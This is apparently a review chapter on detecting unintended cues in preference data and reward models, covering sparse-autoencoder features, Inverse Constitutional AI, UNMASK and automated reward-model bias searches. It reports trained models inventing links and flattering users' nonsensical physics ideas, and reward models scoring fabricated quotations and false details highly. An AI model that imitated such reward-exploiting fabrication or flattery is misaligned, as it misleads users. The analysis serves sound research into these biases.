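In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to seven preference datasets. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness may decide most of the labels there and text embeddings are unlikely to capture it.

They start by training the autoencoder. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers, and subtraction gives the difference $e_\Delta=e_A-e_B$. The autoencoder compresses this into a short list $z$ and then tries to rebuild the original:

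$$z=\text{top}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,e_\Delta+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat e_\Delta=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list has 32 entries, and "top" sets all but the largest to zero, leaving about 4 active per pair on average. Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat e_\Delta$ as close as possible to $e_\Delta$. With so few active entries per pair, the network reconstructs $e_\Delta$ best if each entry stands for a difference that recurs across many pairs.

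An entry is positive if response A has more of the feature and negative if response B does. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive values. When Movva and colleagues tried that restriction, the network learned redundant pairs of features, one for when A had the property and one for when B had it.

Next, the researchers give GPT-5 five pairs with large values of a feature and have it describe what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". They do this five times with different samples. For each description, a smaller model then judges which response fits it better in 300 held-out pairs, and the researchers correlate these judgments with the feature's actual values. They keep the description with the strongest correlation, and they drop the feature if that correlation is not significant after a correction for testing many features.

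On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test. When the researchers used principal components instead of the autoencoder's features, only 4.9 of 32 passed. But the test is fairly easy to pass. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and the average correlation was 0.33.

The last step relates each feature to the annotators' choices. Let $y$ be 1 if the annotator chose A, and let $\ell_\Delta$ be the difference in word count. For each feature $j$, they fit

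$$P(y=1)=\sigma\big(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta\big).$$

With the inputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1, an increase of one standard deviation in $z_j$ multiplies the odds that A wins by $e^{\beta_j}$. The length term is optional, but without it the results include features that effectively measure length.

They also report how much A's predicted win rate changes when A, rather than B, has more of the feature, at equal length. The responses are in random order, so a change of −31 percentage points means that the response with more of the feature is predicted to win about 34.5% of the time and the other response 65.5%.

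### Measurable and expressed preferences

Only the regression uses the labels. Movva and colleagues call the features from the earlier steps *measurable preferences*. These are ways in which the two responses differ, so annotators' choices could in principle reveal a preference. If both responses in every pair used bullet points, the dataset could not show whether anyone liked them. *Expressed preferences* are the features that predict the labels.

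PRISM and Community Alignment have nearly the same purpose and gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values, but their responses vary in different ways. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses to each prompt, with instructions to make their values diverse. Those responses have a fairly consistent style but differ in subject, such as whether they mention social justice or the environment.

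A developer can make this comparison before paying for any labels. In the log-linear model from the first section, DPO adds no weight to a feature that never differs within a pair, so the list of measurable preferences also lists the cues a model could learn from the pairs.

### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested whether the features carry information about the labels by using them to predict the annotators' choices. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a random pair that response A won above a random pair that response B won. Guessing gives 0.5. LMArena is a later name for Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF is Anthropic's preference data, and the Reddit labels come from upvotes.

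| Dataset | Fine-tuned reward model | Regression on full embeddings | Regression on sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 |
| Mean | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 |

On average, the sparse features recover 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They recover only 30% on HH-RLHF but 93% on LMArena, where a few describable features explain nearly everything the reward model could predict.

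On HH-RLHF, the AUC of the sparse features is 0.202 lower than that of the reward model. Most of that gap, 0.142, is already present when the regression uses the full embeddings, so a larger autoencoder could not recover that part. Some of the missing information probably concerns the prompt, because the method embeds only the responses and does not capture whether an answer fits the question. When Movva and colleagues added terms for the interaction between prompt and response, the AUC of the full-embedding regression on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, but the average gain across datasets was less than 0.01.

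Some annotators in Community Alignment explained why they preferred a response, and these explanations were not given to the autoencoder. A language model compared 5,000 of them with the four features active in the same pair. At least one of the four matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

That is decent evidence that the features pick up what annotators noticed. But a random match rate of one in three suggests that some descriptions are general enough to fit many explanations. The researchers also told the judging model to ignore direction, so an annotator who liked a discussion of AI counted as a match for "does not discuss AI". The test therefore can't confirm that the regression gets the direction of a preference right.

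Three outside machine learning researchers also rated 47 of the features that predicted labels. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. Inverse Constitutional AI, a prompting method that the next section describes, produced fewer features that predicted labels.

### Formatting, refusals and other preferences

The table lists some of the features Movva and colleagues found and, for each, the change in win rate at equal length and the share of pairs in which the feature is active.

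| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | avoids sexual content | −14 | 9% |
| Community Alignment | uses narrative prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
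| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The method found the preference for Markdown formatting on LMArena without anyone specifying formatting in advance, and the result agrees with the direct counts by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues. However, the analysis controls only for length, so the figure may also reflect better organisation or a stronger model's tendency to use headings.

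The strongest preference on LMArena is against refusals. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and found that one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied. Annotators overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. The preference for sexual content was just as strong after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal (8.8% of the data), so a dislike of refusals does not fully explain it.

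### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so features from different datasets are not directly comparable. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues chose twelve fairly general descriptions and had a language model judge which response in each of 10,000 random pairs per dataset better fitted each description. They then ran the same regression as before.

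Several preferences changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a preference against it. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance and emphasised harms, but Community Alignment annotators did not.

By the definition in the previous section, these features are unstable. They aren't necessarily spurious, since people may want jokes when browsing a forum but not when testing an assistant. But when a cue's effect reverses between datasets, analysing a mixture of them can hide it, and developers commonly train on mixtures. If responses with jokes win 60% of the time in one dataset and 40% in another of the same size, they win 50% of the time in the mixture, and a single regression would find no effect.

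Annotators within one dataset can also disagree. Movva and colleagues let the coefficient $\beta_j$ vary between the annotators of Community Alignment and measured its spread. The preference for lists over paragraphs varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most variable feature. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, although the dataset as a whole strongly favors lists.

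### The sustainability example

Responses in Community Alignment that emphasise sustainability win only about a third of the time. Indifference to the environment seems an unlikely reason, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The pairs suggest instead that annotators disliked responses that raised sustainability when the user hadn't asked about it. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand for environmental reasons. Another user, a beginner, wanted to build a website, and the rejected response began with the environmental impact of web hosting.

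Annotators were probably rejecting answers that missed the point. The model that wrote the responses had instructions to express diverse values, so it seems to have brought up sustainability whether or not the prompt called for it. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability in general, even in a good answer to a question about recycling.

Here the sparse feature revealed a cue that few people would have thought to test, but the feature's description was misleading about why the cue predicted the label. The likely reason is that responses with the cue tended to be irrelevant to their prompts, which a method that embeds only the responses can't measure directly.

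### Changing the labels

If a feature identifies the examples that teach a behaviour, changing those examples should change the trained model. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, then trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B. They tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models where guessing scores 25%.

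With the original labels, the model scored 8.9%, so it systematically preferred unsafe answers. With 1,000 swapped pairs, it scored 46.2%. Its scores on the benchmark's other subjects, such as mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

The experiment shows that the feature led to pairs with a large influence on safety, but not that those pairs caused the whole problem. Swapping a label both removes a bad example and adds a good one, and 1,000 clear examples in favour of refusing might have improved almost any model that lacked them. Deleting the same pairs instead would separate the two effects.

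### Prompts and answers in instruction data

Instruction data have no rejected response to subtract and no label to regress on, so a researcher can instead look for a feature of the prompts that tends to occur with an apparently unrelated feature of the answers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit for finding such pairs.

The toolkit runs each text through Llama 3.3 70B, and an existing sparse autoencoder converts the model's internal state at each token into values for 65,536 features. For each feature, the toolkit keeps the highest value anywhere in the text and records whether the feature is present. Llama only processes the texts, so it need not be the model that wrote the data or the one that will be fine-tuned on them.

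To find features that occur together, the toolkit uses normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}.$$

The normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) of two features is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose 10% of prompts have feature $i$, 2% of answers have feature $j$, and 1.8% of examples have both. If the features were independent, only 0.2% of examples would have both. Their NPMI is 0.55.

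The features form roughly two billion possible pairs, and most of the strong associations are obvious, such as "dog" with "pet". Jiang and colleagues therefore keep only pairs with a high NPMI whose descriptions differ in meaning. A person then reads examples of the top pairs, since some associations arise only because a feature is poorly described.

Researchers tested the search by hiding 10 artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some artificial texts were in Croatian with many emojis, and others gave baseball rules in slang. The toolkit recovered these combinations. A language model searching the same texts for correlations found the combinations only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. The toolkit needs an autoencoder with the right features. An autoencoder with about 16,000 features on a much smaller model recovered none of the combinations,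 probably because it often lacked the relevant features, such as one for Croatian.

### "I hope it is correct"

Jiang and colleagues then searched 10,000 examples from the instruction data for Tulu 3, an open model trained from Llama-3.1-8B. Features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompts tended to appear with a feature for hope in the answers, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The dataset's creators had put this phrase in the formatting instructions for the model that generated the answers. Jiang and colleagues could not tell whether the creators meant Tulu to learn it.

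A language model that read the same data in batches and proposed 100 correlations missed this one. Most of those it proposed were like the correlation between requests for translations and responses that contain translations.

The correlation did not show whether Tulu had learned the phrase or what would trigger it. The researchers compared parts of the dataset and narrowed the possible triggers to five features of the prompt. They then generated new problems that varied these features independently. The problems had either one part or several numbered parts, and were about either mathematics or coding. Some involved a named or unnamed character, as in a story problem.

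Tulu had learned the phrase and was most likely to use it when a problem had several parts and a character. Such problems triggered the phrase even when they were about coding, while problems with one part and no character triggered it less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned differently from the same starting model, never used the phrase. The cue was therefore partly the form of the question, which has nothing to do with whether an answer needs an expression of hope.

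This experiment goes further than a correlation because it used new prompts with controlled features to test what the trained model responds to. However, a fixed phrase is easy to recognise in an answer, and a habit such as slight overconfidence would be much harder to count.

### Predicting what training will change

Most correlations in a dataset don't come with such a test, and a feature that predicts the labels may have little effect on the trained model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) checked how well sparse features predict the outcome of DPO, using an already instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B model and Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs.

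The researchers trained an autoencoder on this model's internal states, so the features represent distinctions that the model makes. Large autoencoders often split one behaviour into many narrow features, so the researchers grouped features that tended to be active together. For each group, they measured how much more active it was in chosen responses than in rejected ones. They then sampled answers from the model before and after DPO and measured how much each group's activity changed. Predictions based on the differences between chosen and rejected responses accounted for 90% of the variation in this change between groups ($R^2=0.9$).

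A second analysis looked for lessons that apply only to certain prompts. Let $u_{i,m}$ be the chosen response's lead in feature group $m$ for pair $i$, and let $S(k)$ be the pairs whose prompts fit topic $k$ best. The statistic is

$$\Delta_{k,m}=\operatorname{mean}_{i\in S(k)}u_{i,m}-\operatorname{mean}_{i\notin S(k)}u_{i,m}.$$

Subtracting the average for all other prompts removes effects shared across prompts, such as chosen responses being longer and so activating more features. These predictions were less accurate ($R^2=0.58$). Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of many topics, some of which make up only about 0.1% of the data.

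The strangest findings came from rare topics. When users asked for resources on sensitive subjects, the chosen responses had more links. After DPO, the model also gave many more links, and Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's account of its own study, reports that the addresses were almost always invented. On another topic, the model learned to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics, although its results on a general test of flattery hardly changed.

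Dolci also contains many pairs in which the chosen response complies with an unsafe request, often one presented as fiction, and the model's safety score fell after DPO. Goodfire reports a similar loss of safety from the Tulu 3 preference data. Using a different kind of autoencoder and a regression, Movva and colleagues found that responses in that dataset that fulfilled requests against content guidelines had a win rate 10 points higher.

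An $R^2$ of 0.9 is impressive, but the prompts for the before-and-after comparison came from Dolci itself, and the same autoencoder made the prediction and measured the result. The figure shows that training moves the model towards the features of the chosen responses on familiar prompts. It is weaker evidence about new prompts, where a cue causes harm, and it doesn't cover behaviours for which the autoencoder has no feature. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the method, which it is building into a product.

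Sparse features can also be useful after training. *SteerRM* (2026) uses responses in different formats to find which features inside a trained reward model react to formatting, but someone has to name the cue first.

### Short descriptions and rare features

A description of a few words rarely covers everything that activates a feature. On Reddit, one feature described as "gives concise, direct advice" raises the win rate by 31 points, and another, for long, detailed explanations or personal anecdotes, raises it by 29. A third, for detailed responses of several sentences, lowers it by 10. Reddit users are unlikely to have all three preferences at once, so the features must differ in ways that the descriptions leave out. Movva and colleagues recommend treating a description as a starting point and reading response pairs with a range of feature values.

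Features can also miss examples that they should cover. In *feature absorption*, which Jiang and colleagues list among the weaknesses of their toolkit, a general feature stays inactive on examples where a more specific one activates instead. A feature for lists might not activate on lists of ingredients because another feature represents recipes. Counting lists with the general feature would then give too low a number.

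With only 32 features for a whole dataset, an autoencoder is unlikely to have one for a rare cue. In the Community Alignment dataset, an autoencoder with 128 features found 72 distinct, well-described features, compared with 24 for the standard size. Movva and colleagues kept the smaller number because the extra features did not improve label prediction across all seven datasets. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues showed that even rare cues can bias a reward model, so this choice is questionable for finding cues, though sensible for summarising a dataset.

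### Deciding which features are unintended

The regression coefficients measure correlations, and Movva and colleagues don't claim that the features cause people's choices. They point out that a model can learn a feature that predicts the label whether or not that feature influenced the annotator. The harder problem for detection is that the method lists preferences without indicating which ones the developer wanted.

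Some preferences are easy to judge as unwanted, since few developers want a model that prefers unsafe answers. Others are harder to judge. On HH-RLHF, annotators tended to reject responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. The label should measure this preference when the model could have given a useful answer, but the preference rewards a confident guess when the model did not know the answer. The feature has the same description and coefficient in both cases, so someone has to read the pairs and check whether the direct answers were true.

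## Asking language models to propose cues

Movva and colleagues used a language model only to describe features that a sparse autoencoder had already found. A language model can also look for cues itself, by reading examples from a dataset and proposing them in words. Researchers then test each proposal. Because the proposals are guesses, the value of these methods depends mostly on the tests.

### Written principles

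In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses according to a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does the reverse. It starts from a labelled preference dataset and looks for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce the labels.

A language model is given a pair of responses, with a label marking the preferred one, and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method clusters similar suggestions and keeps one from each cluster. A language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, either voting for a response or marking the principle as not relevant. The final list contains the principles with the highest number of correct votes minus wrong votes.

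To test whether such a list of principles carries information about the labels, Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels on human-annotated pairs from AlpacaEval, so that the response annotators had rejected counted as chosen. The original labels would have been a poor test because GPT-4o agrees with most of them without any principles. Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With principles drawn from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs.

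To look for biases, they generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested those on about 13,000 pairs. Choosing the response with a numbered list matched between 62% and 73% of the labels where it applied, depending on the dataset. Choosing the "overly lengthy" response matched 57% on Chatbot Arena and 58% on PRISM. However, GPT-4o-mini marked this principle as relevant to 97% of the pairs in both datasets, and it is unlikely that nearly every pair contains an overly long response. The model was probably picking the longer response, in which case the principle's wording is misleading.

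### Rules that a computer can run

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by pairing every proposed cue with a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example. For negation, the code checks whether a sentence contains "no", "not", "never" or one of 18 other listed words. Unlike a cluster, such a rule needs no interpretation and always gives the same answer for the same example.

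Their main experiment used MNLI, an inference dataset similar to SNLI, with the labels entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction and neutral. They narrowed the candidates down in five steps:

1. GPT-4o read 5,000 examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. This gave 625 candidates.
2. Removing identical rules and near-identical descriptions left 395.
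3. A program ran each rule on the examples that had prompted it. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checked the output against the description, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty code. This left 301.
4. A second search for duplicates merged rules only if they were similarly worded and also true of many of the same examples, which left 172.
5. Statistical tests against the labels, followed by a ranking, reduced these to 10.

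Hiding the labels kept GPT-4o from fitting its rules to them, but it also led GPT-4o to propose whatever recurred in the text. Selecting among the proposed rules therefore depended entirely on the statistics.

### Controlling false discoveries

With 172 rules and three labels, there are 516 possible associations to test. Ravuru and Srivastava used Fisher's exact test, which remains valid when a rule is true of only a few examples. Suppose $K$ of $n$ examples have the label and the rule is true of $m$ examples. If the two are unrelated, the probability that exactly $k$ examples have both is

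$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{n-K}{m-k}}{\binom{n}{m}}.$$

The p-value is the total probability of all outcomes at least as extreme as the observed one. If a third of the examples in a large dataset are contradictions and a rule is true of six examples, the probability that five or more of those six are contradictions is about 0.018.

For so many tests, the usual 5% threshold is too lenient. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets a stricter one that depends on the results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $i$ for which

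$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{516}\times0.05,$$

and accepts every association up to that rank. On average, at most 5% of the accepted associations should then be false. The largest p-value accepted here was about 0.004. Dividing 5% by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) would have set the limit at 0.0001 and lost more real cues.

An association also needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and it had to meet the criteria on 70% of the data and again on the other 30%. Ravuru and Srivastava dropped rules that were true of more than 90% of a label's examples, since these may be part of what the label means. They ranked the rest by an average of the log odds ratio, the share of the label's examples that the rule covers, and how often the rule predicts the label correctly.

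A rule can rank first on the basis of very few examples. The top-ranked rule is true when the first sentence contains "always", "all" or "every" and the second contains "never", "none" or "no". Its odds ratio for contradiction is 10.0, the highest of the ten rules, but the reported percentages imply that it was true of only about six of the 1,500 held-out examples, five of them contradictions.

### Testing whether the classifiers use the cues

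Ravuru and Srivastava then tested whether two small, older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, had learned the ten cues from MNLI. They first screened the cues on examples where the cue suggests the wrong label, such as a sentence pair that has negation in the second sentence but is not a contradiction. If a classifier predicts "contradiction" more often on these examples than on examples without negation, it may rely on the cue. Both models showed this pattern for all ten cues.

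In the main test, GPT-4o rewrote examples so that the rule became false while the relation between the sentences stayed the same. Rerunning the rule confirmed that the cue was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new version without seeing the original label. If an edit failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. A cue counted as exploited if removing it lowered the classifier's average probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.01. The table shows six of the ten cues.

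| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change for BERT (points) | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | both |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | both |
| Absolute terms in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT only |
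| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | neither |

BERT exploited nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa exploited six, and each model exploited the same cues in all three of its training runs. Both models were trained on the same dataset, so no statistic computed from the labels could have predicted the difference between them.

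Ravuru and Srivastava cite the cue that neither model exploited as evidence that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model relies on the cue. That is true in general, but this cue is a weak example because its result is better read as inconclusive. Only 27 distinct examples yielded usable edits, and a test with that many examples would detect an effect of the observed size only 34% of the time. BERT's probability also fell by 7.4 points, more than it did for two of the cues that passed.

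A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half of them from a dataset of online comments, and found that 94 kept the correct label. But an edit can satisfy the rule without removing the cue. In one published example, the second sentence denies that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The edit made four rules false at once, so it can't show which of the four cues mattered. It also kept the negation, which the rule missed because its word list includes "can't" but not "cannot". If a classifier relies on negation in general, such edits will understate that reliance.

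CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity, allows a comparison between the proposed rules and ordinary word-label statistics. The ten words most associated with toxicity were all insults. The ten rules included mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation, and covered six of the eight identity groups that the dataset's annotators had recorded. Ravuru and Srivastava used each set of cues to retrain BERT's last layer on balanced groups. Accuracy on the worst group was 71.8% with the proposed rules, 68.2% with word statistics that had passed the same significance tests, and 59.0% with ordinary training. With a different retraining method, however, plain word statistics did better than the proposed rules (69.3% versus 66.0%).

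### Why no sentiment words counted as exploited

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the method on film reviews from two datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. The surviving rules were lists of words such as "superb" or "awful", with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the twenty rules had enough examples for the editing test, and BERT relied on none of them. Removing the words changed BERT's probabilities by an average of only 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 points on IMDB.

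The paper treats this as a sign that the filter works. Sentiment words express what the label measures, so they are not spurious, and a sound test should reject them. Retraining BERT to depend less on them also did not help on IMDB, where accuracy went from 92.1% to 91.9%.

The test probably did not reject these words *because* they are legitimate. It measures whether the prediction changes when a word is removed and the sentiment stays the same, which does not separate legitimate words from spurious ones. An IMDB review has 231 tokens on average, so a review that loses "terrible" probably contains other complaints, and an accurate classifier will still classify it as negative even if it gave "terrible" a lot of weight. SST-2 sentences are much shorter, but GPT-4o had to keep them negative, so it had to express the complaint in some other way.

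Measuring the change in probability also hides effects when a classifier is very confident. If the log-odds of "negative" fall from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%, which is below the 3-point threshold.

The toxicity results are further evidence against the paper's reading. Insults such as "idiot" are as much a part of toxicity as "awful" is of a bad review. Yet removing insults lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points, the largest effect of any cue in that dataset, and the method counted them as exploited, so a legitimate feature can pass the editing test. The sentiment result does show that correlation with the label isn't enough to pass, although it comes from a single training run of one model. Adding a meaningless word to most of the positive reviews before training, then checking whether the test detects it, would be more informative.

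### Preference labels in RewardBench 2

The steps that don't need a trained model also work on preference data. Ravuru and Srivastava ran them separately on each of the six parts of RewardBench 2, the benchmark that Movva and colleagues used for their safety test. The table gives some of the associations they found.

| Part | Rule for the response | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
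| Focus | has more than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | has more than three bullet points | rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | refuses a request about personal information | chosen | 161 |
| Math | contains "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | has Markdown headers | chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | names a Harry Potter house | chosen | 3.6 |

Developers use RewardBench 2 to evaluate reward models, not to train them, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model on it. They describe the results as recovering known reward-model biases, but the results concern only the benchmark's labels. In the Focus part, long responses tend to be rejected, the reverse of the usual length bias. The finding is still useful to anyone who relies on the benchmark, since a reward model that simply gave long answers low scores would do well on that part.

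Several of these rules are probably not spurious. The safety label should presumably reward refusing to reveal someone's personal information. The paper attributes the Harry Potter rule to annotation noise, but a simpler explanation is that someone asked for the name of a house.

In Precise_IF, the part that covers precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidates reached significance. According to the paper, this could mean that the responses contain no surface cue, or that they contain one the rules can't express. Instructions differ between prompts, so a single rule about length or formatting would be right for some prompts and wrong for others.

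### Searching a trained reward model

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, skip the dataset and search a trained reward model. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, which was then first on RewardBench 2. For an attribute $A$, such as "ends with the phrase 'Hope this helps!'", a language model edits responses to produce pairs $y_{+A}$ and $y_{-A}$ that should differ only in the attribute. The reward model's preference for it is

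$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{+A})-r(x,y_{-A})\big],$$

and $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the attribute. The attribute counts as a bias if $R(A)>0$ and $J(A)<0.5$, meaning that the reward model likes it and the judge does not.

The search covers one topic at a time, such as requests for a how-to guide. Several open models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model then reads the scored answers and proposes attributes that might explain the differences in score. Wang and colleagues did not tell this model that they were looking for reward model biases, because they expected that it would otherwise just propose well-known ones.

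After removing duplicates, the method measures $R$ and $J$ for each candidate, discards the weakest, and favours those that no other candidate beats on both measures. A language model then writes four variations of each remaining candidate, and the cycle repeats. The final candidates go through a stricter test on new prompts, with edits by models from three companies in case one model's edits also change something else.

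The search started from 20 topics and produced 17 candidates that also passed a manual check. Ten of them were significant for both the reward model and the judge on a final set of unseen prompts.

The oddest finding was that the reward model often gave higher scores to text with extra spaces between the words. The table shows how the search found this.

| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
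|---|---|---|---|
| Start | minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The search took this direction because one sampled answer contained a typing error. The reward model penalized both typing errors and doubled words, so a method that kept only successful proposals would have stopped there. The bias was common but not universal on conversational topics.

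Another search, using questions about plausible events that never happened, found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with short, invented quotations from officials. For example, when a user asked whether a video game update secretly let players on different systems play together, the original answer was that the model couldn't verify this, and the edited one added a made-up statement from the game's developer. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias, so they wrote a new attribute by hand, which was to include specific false details that were not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.5 on average, but the judge preferred the altered answer only 16% of the time. The search had found a special case of this bias, so its descriptions are best treated as leads to test, like the descriptions of sparse features.

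### Repeated search and planted biases

Wang and colleagues tested whether the repeated rounds improved the results by comparing three searches that each tested 320 attributes. One used five rounds of variations, another used three, and the last tested all 320 at once. Searches with more rounds found stronger and more varied biases. But the researchers ran each search only once, and only six topics yielded any biases, so they call for more runs before drawing firm conclusions.

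They also tested recall, the share of real biases that the method finds. Nobody knows all the biases of a real reward model, so they planted some. They added a bonus to the reward whenever a response opened with a word like "Sure", had section headers or contained a list. In place of the judge, they used the same reward model with a penalty instead of a bonus. They added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects a reward.

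The proposing model often suggested the planted attribute even when the bonus was tiny compared with the noise. The number of sampled responses with the attribute mattered more than the size of the bonus, and recall was best when many responses had it and many did not. This suggests that the model mostly proposes ways in which the responses visibly differ, whether or not they go with higher scores, and that the later measurements are what separate the cues that affect scores from the rest.

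The recall test covered only the initial proposals, with ten trials per setting. Its three attributes are among the first anyone would suggest for chatbot responses, so high recall on them is little evidence of high recall on unfamiliar cues. The sampled responses did not contain triple spacing, and the search found it only through variations. Planting a similarly strange cue would make the test harder and more useful.

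### Tracing a bias to its source

A search of the trained model can find cues that no one could find by counting in the preference data, but it doesn't show where the bias came from. Skywork-V2-8B began as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through several stages of training. The higher scores it gives to text with triple spaces could come from the preference pairs, from that earlier training, or from the way the network happens to score text unlike its training data.

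The preference data are easy to check for extra spaces. A text search can find every pair in which only one response has them, and the win rate of those responses would show whether the labels favour them. If there are no such pairs, the labels did not teach the preference directly, and removing examples will not be a simple fix. Invented details are much harder to trace because someone would have to check the facts in every response.

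A bias in a reward model may also never affect the language model trained against it. Wang and colleagues note that some of their biased responses are very unlike anything the language model would normally write, so it might never produce them during training.

### Training a model to propose better explanations

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a proposer on the results of testing its suggestions, whereas a general-purpose language model does not learn from its failed proposals. The proposer sees two responses that a reward model has scored and suggests behaviours that might explain the difference. To test each suggestion, an editing model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it, the suggestion counts as good. DPO then trains the proposer to prefer good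 suggestions to failed ones.

For one reward model, this raised the share of suggestions that passed in both directions from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. About half of the suggestions still failed, so the tests are still needed.

He and colleagues used 50 pairs scored by another reward model to identify six possible biases, including padding, polished language, restating the user's own details and adding precise-sounding uncertainty. They then trained the reward model on pairs in which the rejected response showed one of these biases. Its score on a benchmark of such exploits rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on finding the right biases.

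### Cues that proposers and rules miss

Rules written as code can only test what a short program can check. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes topic, style and anything else that depends on meaning. For example, code can count apologies but can't reliably recognise flattery, which need not contain any particular word.

Descriptions in ordinary language can cover flattery, but a language model then has to decide whether it is present, and it sometimes gets this wrong. Ravuru and Srivastava measured such errors using ten simple features that a program could check. Qwen3-32B agreed with the program 94% of the time, and 85% when a feature combined two conditions. The smallest model they tried agreed only 58% of the time on combined conditions. They could not measure the errors for flattery because no program can reliably detect it.

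Proposers also tend to suggest cues that people already discuss. GPT-4o proposed word overlap and negation for MNLI, but its training text very likely included research on these cues in inference datasets, so this is weak evidence that it can discover new ones. RewardExplainer's training data included collections built around known reward-model exploits, which also pushes its suggestions toward known cues. The language model that missed "I hope it is correct" in Tulu 3's instruction data also proposed mostly obvious correlations.

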